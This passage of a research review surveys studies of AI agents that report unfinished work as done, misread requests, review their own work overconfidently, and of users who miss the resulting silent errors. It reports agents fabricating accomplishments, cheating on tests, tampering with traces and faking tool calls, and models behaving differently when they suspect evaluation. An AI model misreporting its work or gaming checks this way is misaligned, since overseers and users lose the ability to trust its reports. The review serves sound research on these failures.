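
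The test probably inflated some of these rates. Many prompts required a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice answer, which left little room to explain a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the rate of undisclosed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. People also ask for fixed formats in practice, and the higher figures are still relevant to those requests.

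In another experiment, an agent received a tool for reporting failure. This cut undisclosed failures with the unreadable file from 92.5% to 25.0%, but silent use of the substitute file fell only from 52.5% to 45.0%. Perhaps an agent no longer treats the task as failed once it has found something it can use.

*DecepEval* (2026) adds that agents deceived more often when they had an incentive to. In one of its cases, an agent had to revoke a login credential but could not reach the system that held it. The agent correctly noted that it did not know whether the credential was still valid, but then reported the revocation process as complete.

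### What developers and METR report

AI companies publish the results of their own tests in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's June 2026 card includes a direct test of completion reports, in which a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8, both newer models.

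This is hard to reconcile with OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The results may differ because a failing test produces an error message that the model can repeat in its summary, while an unopened file produces no message. Models may have learned to report the failures they can see without learning to check for work they never did. If so, the improvement would help less when an agent works on the wrong task, because misreading a request doesn't produce an error message either.

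Other evidence from developers is mixed. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's June card, reports that Mythos 5 skipped checks that took almost no effort and presented guesses as facts during real work inside the company. The card draws on 886 sessions. Yet Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, rates the model's overall misaligned behaviour as low. Both may be right, since an overall rating can be low even if one kind of failure is common.

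Newer models aren't always more honest. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to lie, which is a different problem from an agent that overstates what it did without being asked.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a problem closer to working on the wrong goal. It says earlier models sometimes mistook a message meant to steer a task for a new goal and lost track of the original request. OpenAI says Astra handles such messages better. A model that made this mistake could still describe its work on the new goal accurately.

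Developers' figures can be hard for outsiders to interpret. OpenAI (2026) changed some of the alignment tests in Astra's system card after publication and added new results in an appendix, so readers comparing models need to check that the test versions match. Two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) complained that the card did not give the number of questions in an internal hallucination test.

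Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. If models report more honestly when they think someone is checking, developers' tests will underestimate misreporting.

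METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, has also found that models overstate what they have done. As Smyth and colleagues recount, its 2026 risk report describes more cheating on its hardest tasks, and cases in which agents fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. METR later investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their traces and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Comparing an agent's report with its trace is useful only if the agent can't alter the trace.

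### Does training reward looking finished?

A common explanation for overclaiming is that training rewards the appearance of success. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. If the grader sees only the final message, it can't tell finished work from a convincing false claim.

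A simple invented scoring scheme shows how this could favour false claims. Suppose an agent hasn't finished a task. If it claims success and the grader believes it, it gets 1 point. If the grader catches the false claim, it gets 0. If it admits that the work is incomplete, it gets r points. Let q be the probability that the grader catches a false claim. The average score for claiming success is then 1 − q, so training favours the false claim whenever

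1 − q > r.

If an agent earns half a point for admitting failure, one point for a false claim of success that the grader misses and nothing for one it catches, false claims score higher on average unless the grader catches at least half of them. If the developer also deducts a point for each false claim caught, the average score for a false claim becomes 1 − 2q, where q is the share caught, and the grader needs to catch only a quarter of them. Developers can therefore make honesty score higher than false claims by checking more carefully, penalizing false claims or giving more credit for admissions.

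Smyth and colleagues also describe how models could learn to overclaim without ever fooling a grader. If the training tasks were all easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, finishing the task and saying it was finished would have earned the same scores. The difference would show only later, on a task long enough that finishing it took much more effort than claiming to have finished.

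Some of the best evidence for the training explanation comes from OpenAI. The company attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure, which corresponds to raising r. Nolan reports that in 2025 OpenAI also acknowledged that its Codex agent sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible programming tasks, including changes to code that didn't exist.

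The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change in training, but they still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. Perhaps learning to admit that a task is impossible doesn't teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a boring one. Later training could also have weakened the effect.

Human graders have biases that could push models in the same direction. Smyth and colleagues cite research which found that people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were, and that training on human feedback made models more convincing without making them correspondingly more accurate. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that graders also preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough. Developers then rewarded brevity to keep costs down, and Singhal thinks that rewarding it too much teaches models to do less than the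 user asked.

*Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Mythos Preview, mentions occasional cases in which the model considered how a grader would score its work without saying so in its visible reasoning. It also reports a large drop in misleading claims about the model's own actions, so awareness of graders doesn't necessarily lead to more overclaiming.

Some of Advani's results fit the explanation less well. If agents overclaim because real work takes effort, false claims should be most common on hard tasks. METR's finding about cheating fits this prediction, but in AppWorld, agents claimed success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. Those were older models, and an agent that fails an easy task may not detect the failure. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training causes overclaiming. A good experiment would train some copies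 of a model with graders that can see the trace and others with graders that can't, then compare the copies' reports.

An agent that has misread its goal doesn't need such an incentive to write "done", because it believes it has finished. Training could still have contributed to the misreading. A grader that rewards finished-looking work may give no credit for asking a clarifying question or noting that the request had two possible meanings. In the data-science tasks of Stoisser and colleagues, some agents noticed the ambiguity but left it out of their reports. This is consistent with such training, though it could have other causes.

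### When the wrong task passes the test

Suppose an agent in OverclaimBench was asked to decide whether the payments service was ready for release, but misunderstood and reviewed the code style instead. It could read all 221 files and accurately report that it had, and the trace check would find no overclaim. The planted defects might still expose the mistake, but only because the researchers had listed in advance what a useful review should mention.

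A final-state check can likewise detect that an agent did the wrong task only if someone has written down the right one, and it covers only what that person thought to include. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues of runs that an earlier version of the benchmark had marked as successful. In 27% to 78% of those runs, the agent broke procedural rules, for example by skipping a required policy check.

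## Experiments on whether agents can tell that their work is wrong

An agent that misreads a request usually misses the error when it checks its work, because it checks against the same misreading. Suppose an agent misreads 10 of 100 requests and makes ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong sign in a formula, in another 10. If it then finds and fixes 8 of the ordinary mistakes but none of the misreadings, the total falls from 20 errors to 12, and misreadings go from half of the errors to 10 of the 12. If this argument is right, misreadings will become a larger share of the errors that reach users as agents get better at checking their own work.

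The numbers are invented, and the argument assumes that the agent never reconsiders what the request meant. There is little direct evidence on misread requests, but several experiments test closely related situations.

### Tests written after faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models write programs for short exercises and kept only those that gave wrong outputs but had no obvious faults. Each model then wrote tests for a faulty program, either continuing the conversation in which it had supposedly written the program or starting a new one that contained only the task description. A test counted as catching the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests from continued conversations caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests from new conversations.

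Another comparison used only new conversations, some of which included the faulty program alongside the description. Including the program lowered the detection rate by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the description while keeping the program lowered it by only another 1.9 points on average. The models seem to have relied on the program to determine what the right behaviour was.

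Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests when it worked from the description alone. When it had to question and revise its tests after seeing the code, it wrote 7,789 but caught fewer faults.

This supports the argument that tests an agent writes for its own code repeat its mistakes, though only some of the faults will have come from misreading the description. Konstantinou and colleagues also tried vaguer descriptions on one set of exercises. Tests based on these still caught 11 to 14 percentage points more of the faults than tests written with the code in view. Writing tests in a new conversation can therefore help even when the request is unclear, but the model may misread the request in the same way. The models were mostly small, and even the tests they wrote without seeing the code missed three-quarters of the faults.

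Tests for larger projects can be just as uninformative. In one example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming email. It chose messages that the program had already seen, so nothing was supposed to happen. A function that did nothing but return zero would also have passed the tests. Agents in this benchmark also occasionally tested a different scenario from the one requested because they had misunderstood the code.

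A passing test is still some evidence that an agent's code is correct. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines the first test the agent passed in each of 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B. In about half of the runs, the agent had picked the file or module that the hidden grading tests belonged to, and its code later passed the hidden tests 72% of the time. The pass rate was 60% when the agent ran other tests from the project or only its own script.

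### Confidence before, during and after the work

Researchers can also ask an agent how likely its work is to be right. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues did this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks that required changes to about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but not run code.

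Before the work, the estimating agent saw only the task and the project. During the work, it also saw the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) but not the steps. In a final condition, it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
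| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after a normal review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after a normal review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The percentages show how well the estimates are calibrated. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the patches to which it gives an 80% chance will work. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts estimates into bands and averages the gap between confidence and results:

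ECE = Σ p(b) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here p(b) is the share of estimates in band b, accuracy(b) is the share of those estimates that proved right, and confidence(b) is the average estimate in that band. After a normal review, the error was 0.42 for GPT, 0.66 for Gemini and 0.37 for Claude, where 0 is perfect.

AUROC measures discrimination, which is whether successes receive higher estimates than failures. An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. If the agent had given every GPT patch a 35% chance of success, it would have been well calibrated overall, but its estimates wouldn't have helped a user decide which patches to inspect. With estimates of 99% for every success and 98% for every failure, it would have been very overconfident, but a user could have sorted the patches perfectly.

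The three models were poor at both. An agent that always answered 50% would have had a lower mean squared error than every row of the table. The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than normal reviews did, even though the estimates used less information. The differences may be due to chance. For Claude, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards.

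Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the agent's attention away from what made the task hard. In one of their examples, the task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was not knowing the exact setting the browser engine expected. After seeing the patch, it gave 82%, listed what the patch added and wrote that the "logic seems sound". The patch failed, though not necessarily because of that setting.

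This explanation is worrying for wrong-goal work such as the memes page, which can look just as coherent as the right work.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that overconfidence also arises because an agent that has committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the agents that reviewed the patches had not written them.

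Claude's average confidence in success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three-quarters, but the drop was not a useful warning. Estimates for runs that later succeeded stayed within about 5 points of those for runs that later failed, so a user who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. Claude's average confidence in the finished patches was then 61%, perhaps because the reviewer saw a tidy result and not the difficulties in producing it.

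### A reviewer told to find bugs

In the study's most encouraging example, a patch was supposed to make an identifier available in OpenLibrary's search results, and it added the identifier to the list of fields that the search retrieves. A normal reviewer thought this looked right and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to find bugs followed the data further and noticed that the code preparing the results would still leave the identifier out. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

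But the prompt often made less difference. In the example that opens the paper, a normal reviewer gave a faulty patch 92%, and the reviewer told to look for bugs still gave it 85%.

Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the reviewers learned anything new by looking for bugs. Doing so lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points for successful patches and 12 points for failed ones. This improved calibration because the estimates had been too high, but subtracting about 11 points from each would have done the same. Rescaling the normal estimates did even better, with a calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30.

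The prompt may have helped the other two models tell failures from successes. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, but the difference between failures and successes was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The more sceptical review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, which is cheap if it catches even a few expensive errors.

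Using a different model as the reviewer did not solve the problem. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT rated Gemini's patches more harshly than its own, but Gemini gave GPT's patches an average of 91%. Agreement between models was also misleading. Before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Reviewing may also get harder as agents improve. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three language models judged patches by 35 programming agents. On a given task, the judges were more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from an agent that could solve more tasks, with an average correlation of 0.82. This held for GPT-6 Sol as well as for older judges. A likely reason is that stronger agents make subtler mistakes.

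None of these experiments tests misread requests separately from other errors. A bug-finding reviewer's one advantage over the original agent is that it reads the request afresh. In the OpenLibrary case this was enough, because the request made clear what the result had to contain. For "could we paginate?", a reviewer could at most point out that the phrase usually means page links and suggest asking the user.

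### Confidence in a data analysis

An analysis can reach the wrong conclusion without any error message or failed test. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2-Codex a yes-or-no research question about each of 11 datasets. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

The researchers ran each analysis 100 times with changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns or stating at the start which answer the user expected. They ran it another 100 times after shuffling every column, which destroys any relationship in the data. To pass both checks, the answers on the real data had to average clearly above 50 and overlap little with the answers on the shuffled data.

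Of the 11 datasets, five passed. For another five, the average answer was no. The last, about schools, produced a weak yes on average, but the answers were too similar to those the agent gave on shuffled data, which contained only noise. A single run could still produce a yes for any of the 11, so a user who ran the analysis once might have received an unsupported yes for the six that did not pass. Some of the strong yes answers on shuffled data came from runs in which the agent tried several statistical tests and relied on the most favourable one.

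Rewolinski and colleagues then asked a supervising agent to read each analysis and predict how many of 100 slightly different reruns would give a more positive answer. The correlation between its predictions and the actual results was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. Unlike the confident reviewers of the programming tasks, this agent hedged, with most predictions between 30 and 70, but its hedging was a poor guide to which conclusions were unstable.

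Rerunning an analysis is therefore more informative than asking the agent how sure it is, although it won't expose a misreading that every run shares.

### Finishing a task and recognising that it is finished

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested 20 models as agents in simulated houses, on tasks such as finding an object and switching it on. The agents saw only images from their own viewpoint and were not told whether an action had worked. They had to end each run with a report on the state of the task. The researchers used two scores, one for completing the task and one for both completing it and reporting it correctly.

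| | Completed | Completed and correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% |

Doubao and InternVL were about equally good at the tasks, but InternVL often failed to detect that it had finished. In 201 of the 399 runs in which it reached the goal, it kept going until it ran out of steps, mostly moving around the house.

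GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem, making false reports in 54.0% and 69.9% of all runs, respectively. The small gap between Sonnet's two scores doesn't show good judgment, because a model that nearly always reports success will be right whenever it succeeds.

Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether these agents misjudged the scene or reported success to quit. Some may have worked on the wrong thing, because switching on the wrong lamp, for example, would presumably also count as no progress.

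The researchers then told the agents whenever an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. Gemini's completion rate rose by 13.9 points, and it correctly reported nearly all of the additional completions. Sonnet's false reports fell by 23 points, but it ran out of steps more often, and its combined score rose by only 0.9 points. Better information about individual actions mainly helped the agents that could already recognise the goal.

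### Results for newer models

AI companies have since replaced most of these models. The closest thing to a replication on recent models is *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude 5.5, on 100 household tasks in a simulator. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier work, for example by making the agent drop an object. The agents predicted which parts of each task they would complete, then judged afterwards which parts they had completed.

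All eight models were still generally overconfident, but their confidence was more informative than that of the older models on programming tasks. AUROC for judgments made afterwards ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. This was higher than for judgments made beforehand in five models and lower in three, so the results don't clearly support the earlier hint that agents discriminate better before seeing the work. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues measured whether confidence separated right judgments from wrong ones, so an agent that confidently and correctly reported a failure scored well, and because their agents could look at the results of their own actions.

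One of their cases closely resembles the misread goals in the argument. An agent told to wash its face and eat some bread picked up an eggplant instead of the bread. It reported progress with 99% confidence, ate the eggplant, and reported progress again with 96% confidence, explaining, "I infer bread was consumed." It had understood the instruction but mistaken the eggplant for bread, and its check relied on the same mistake. Another model classified the cases in which GPT-6 Luna reported progress although nothing relevant had changed, and attributed 71.3% of them to wrong objects.

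The robot tests in *CodeActionBench* also suggest that agents are getting better at telling when their work is wrong. GPT-6 Astra reported failure in 14 of its 20 failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 26 of 79. Neither often expressed doubt about work that had succeeded.

Not all agents are overconfident. In a preliminary study, *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to predict their scores on hidden tests after rebuilding existing programs from scratch. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes predicted a score in the mid-90s when its real score was below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points, though its scores were so high that it had little room to overrate itself. On the source code of PHP, a programming language, Sol and Opus 5 both predicted about 70%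 but scored 7% and 14.5%, respectively.

The effect of the question's timing may depend on the kind of work. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that halfway through long web searches, agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs went on to succeed. Confidence predicted the outcome much better near the end. By then, a search agent may have found a source that settles the answer, whereas the reviewers of the SWE-bench Pro patches could not run the code.

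In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their own scores on average. Giving them more information about the task reduced this error, but giving them more reasoning had almost no effect. When an agent misreads a request, the missing information is what the user meant, and the agent may have to ask for it.

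## Experiments on whether users notice silent errors

If an agent can't tell that its work is wrong, the user has to find the error. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows how people look for such errors and where they fail. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or ask the agent about it before submitting it. Each participant received two correct functions, two with a silent defect and two with a defect that made the supplied checks fail.

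Participants could submit a function only after it passed those checks. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality and could miss some requirements, but participants still fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%).

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the silent defect, they rated their confidence that the function met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed it.

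### Where the checking went wrong

Most participants checked the agent's work. The researchers reviewed the participants' messages to the agent, test inputs and edits to see how far each case got.

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent's code had a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| A check addressed a requirement of the task | 40 |
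| A check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. The biggest drop is from 65 to 40. In 23 cases, people only reran the example they had been given, asked the agent to "check" its solution or did something similarly general. These cases and the six in which people relied on the supplied checks alone make up 29 of the 43 misses. In five more, they tested a requirement unrelated to the defect. People who produced the right evidence usually understood it, but in five cases they didn't realise that the output they were looking at exposed the defect. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

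One task shows why general checks achieved so little. The agent had to write a function that added up a gym member's charges, subtracted refunds and ignored cancelled charges. The silent defect treated refunds like cancellations, so the function ignored them too. With some invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
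| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

Testing the cancelled charge is sensible because the brief mentions it, but the faulty function handles that case correctly. Only a test with a refund exposes the problem. A participant could run the other two tests repeatedly and become more confident in a function that never issues refunds.

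This was the easiest of the six defects, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed the hardest, which was in a function meant to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The function also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. Average confidence on that task was still 4.08. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

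Some participants asked the agent to write the tests. Experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that tests written with the faulty code in view tend to miss its faults, so these tests may have raised participants' confidence more than they justified.

### Time, skill and the feeling of having been thorough

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairs, because the clock ran until they handed in the function. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. These programmers had nothing to repair, so their times include only the judging. Those who correctly rejected a faulty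 assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. Closer inspection does seem to go with better detection, although people may also look longer because they already suspect something.

Frequent typing was a poor sign of careful checking. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed a silent defect and 43% when they missed it. During the pauses, they may have been rereading the brief or thinking about unusual inputs. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would catch a defect.

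Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better indicator of whether they had caught a silent defect than their confidence was. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when participants caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed one. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so catching a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

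Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, perhaps because using agents a lot teaches people to get work out of them but not to check it. The less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. This is a problem because an agent lets them produce code they could not have written and may be unable to judge.

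Kaufman and Murali found no such benefit from skill, as neither programming experience nor Python expertise predicted how well people judged the assertions. The difference between the studies could be due to chance, because the other study's groups were small. It could also come from the task, since judging one dense line of logic may depend less on programming experience than finding and fixing a fault in a whole function does.

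### Approving a plausible statement

Some researchers, including Lahiri, hope that users will be able to check assertions, which are short, exact statements of what code should do, instead of the code itself. If people could judge assertions reliably, this would be a good defence against agents doing the wrong task.

The programmers in the experiment correctly accepted 74% of the correct assertions but correctly rejected only 49% of the faulty ones, about as well as if they had tossed a coin. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases. Since half of the assertions were correct, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an assertion was correct after a programmer had approved it:

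0.74 / (0.74 + 0.51) ≈ 0.59.

Approval by a programmer therefore raised the probability only from 50% to 59%.

In one example, a function returned the numbers that two lists had in common, without duplicates. The faulty assertion required a number to appear twice in the result if it appeared twice in the first list. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returned a single 1, so the assertion would have failed. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, whereas 92% of those who saw the correct one recognised that it was right.

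Some assertions came with a plain-English explanation, but even accurate explanations did not improve people's judgments. People who read explanations that left out a condition were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had no explanation, and were more confident (4.25 compared with 3.99). The researchers' statistical test for accuracy compared incomplete explanations with exact ones, and the incomplete ones did worse. A completion report can be incomplete in the same way, as the agent's message about the memes page was.

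### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, each round of three tasks contained one visible failure and one silent defect. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. This is a weak test of whether a visible failure makes people more careful, because half of the "before" cases were in the second round, when everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

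Within a round, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. A single success seems to have restored participants' trust.

But those 11 cases came from six people. The paper's totals also differ slightly, since the two groups add up to 13 fixed defects out of 35, while the 40% reported for the same cases implies 14. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's success rate doubles from 9% to 18%. The researchers call the result suggestive, and it is too weak to base a warning system on yet.

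Feedback on past work had a clearer effect. After the first round, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to do extra checking, but when their checks exposed a defect, they recognised it in 19 of 20 cases, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. Practice may explain some of the improvement. One participant also said that the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". People who use agents at work seldom get such feedback on the errors they miss.

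Their confidence hardly changed after the feedback, falling from 4.17 to 4.09 on tasks with silent defects. Other evidence suggests that people adjust too little to the errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on further diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

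If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, and had cared only about their average winnings, using it would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents to them, depending on their group. That value was 20 cents lower for the group that saw the most failures than for the group that saw the fewest, but bids were only 6 cents lower. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but the difference was small and not statistically significant.

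Participants learned the result of every attempt, so this experiment measured how much people rely on a tool after seeing its errors, not whether they can find those errors. Silent failures would presumably lower bids even less. If five of ten tasks failed silently, a user who notices 39% of such failures would notice about two.

### Assumptions that nobody thought to check

The tasks so far had predetermined correct answers. In Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), some errors are closer to pursuing the wrong goal. Twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the twelve final answers were wrong.

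In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two of the twelve participants noticed this assumption. One noticed because the agent mentioned it, and the other happened to be watching the screen at the right moment.

The participants had not always decided exactly what they were asking, either. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and the original request did not specify which price to use. Of the three people who noticed this, one wanted the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price.

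The researchers tried to make such assumptions easier to see. In their last study, 12 new participants judged the agent's finished answers, half of which were wrong. They had the usual record of the agent's steps for every answer, and for some answers they also had a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the assumptions the agent had made. Judging by the published percentages, participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with the lists and the same number without them. They tended to find errors somewhat faster with the lists. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the lists, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without.

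The size of that increase is very uncertain because the study had so few participants. The checklist may also have misled them, because it showed a green tick whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if the record was wrong. In an earlier study with three other displays, participants who accepted a wrong answer often defended their decision by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. That is a poor test when the agent has misread its goal, because every step can be reasonable given the misreading.

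The list of assumptions may be worth testing again, though. Three participants disagreed with assumptions on it and would have changed them if the task had been their own. But the tasks came from a benchmark with official answers, and the researchers had asked participants to imagine making the requests. Someone who actually lived in Seattle and wanted to go to the aquarium would have had more reason to object.

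### Checking is tiring, and people may not feel it

Repeated checking could also wear people down. *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of a paper by Fan, Liu and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 60 people did Python tasks with and without an AI assistant. The assistant made the work feel lighter and helped people finish faster and more correctly. But stress and fatigue rose from one task to the next, and "verification load" partly accounted for the rise. The researchers measured this load with an index based on failed runs, rewritten code, pauses, switching and the time before the code first compiled. The index probably doesn't measure checking alone, since someone struggling with a task would also score high.

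People may not notice the extra effort of working with a chatbot. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 20 computer science students to read short Java programs, sometimes with a chatbot's help. Every few seconds a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student pressed a button. Slower presses indicate that a task is taking more of a person's attention. With the chatbot, reactions were 11.2% slower, even after the researchers removed the periods when students were typing. They were still 6.9% slower in a later quiz without the chatbot. The students' ratings of their workload did not change.

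The chatbot also did not measurably improve participants' understanding, though most quiz scores were too close to the maximum to show much improvement. The added load could come from switching between a chat window and the code as well as from checking what the chatbot wrote. Neither experiment tested whether tired people miss more silent errors. That seems likely, but testing it would take much longer sessions.

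### When the requirement is only in the user's head

Participants in the Python experiment could reread their brief, and the programmers who judged assertions had a function that the researchers told them to treat as correct. Users who have only an idea of what they want might find errors easier or harder to notice.

Silent errors might be easier to notice in work people requested for themselves, because they know their own wishes without having to study them. The participants who missed the refund defect had read about refunds only a few minutes earlier, in somebody else's brief. A gym manager who issues refunds every week would probably have tried one first. People also check results against ideas they haven't written down. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), 11 of 16 people who had given an AI a programming task examined the code by hand, partly to check that it followed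 the approach they had in mind. That count doesn't measure how many departures from the approach they would have caught.

Work on the wrong goal may also differ more from what the user wanted than a function that mishandles one unusual input, and larger errors are easier to notice. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to score teaching videos and then showed them an AI system's scores for the same videos. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Experts objected to 29% of the scores wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four.

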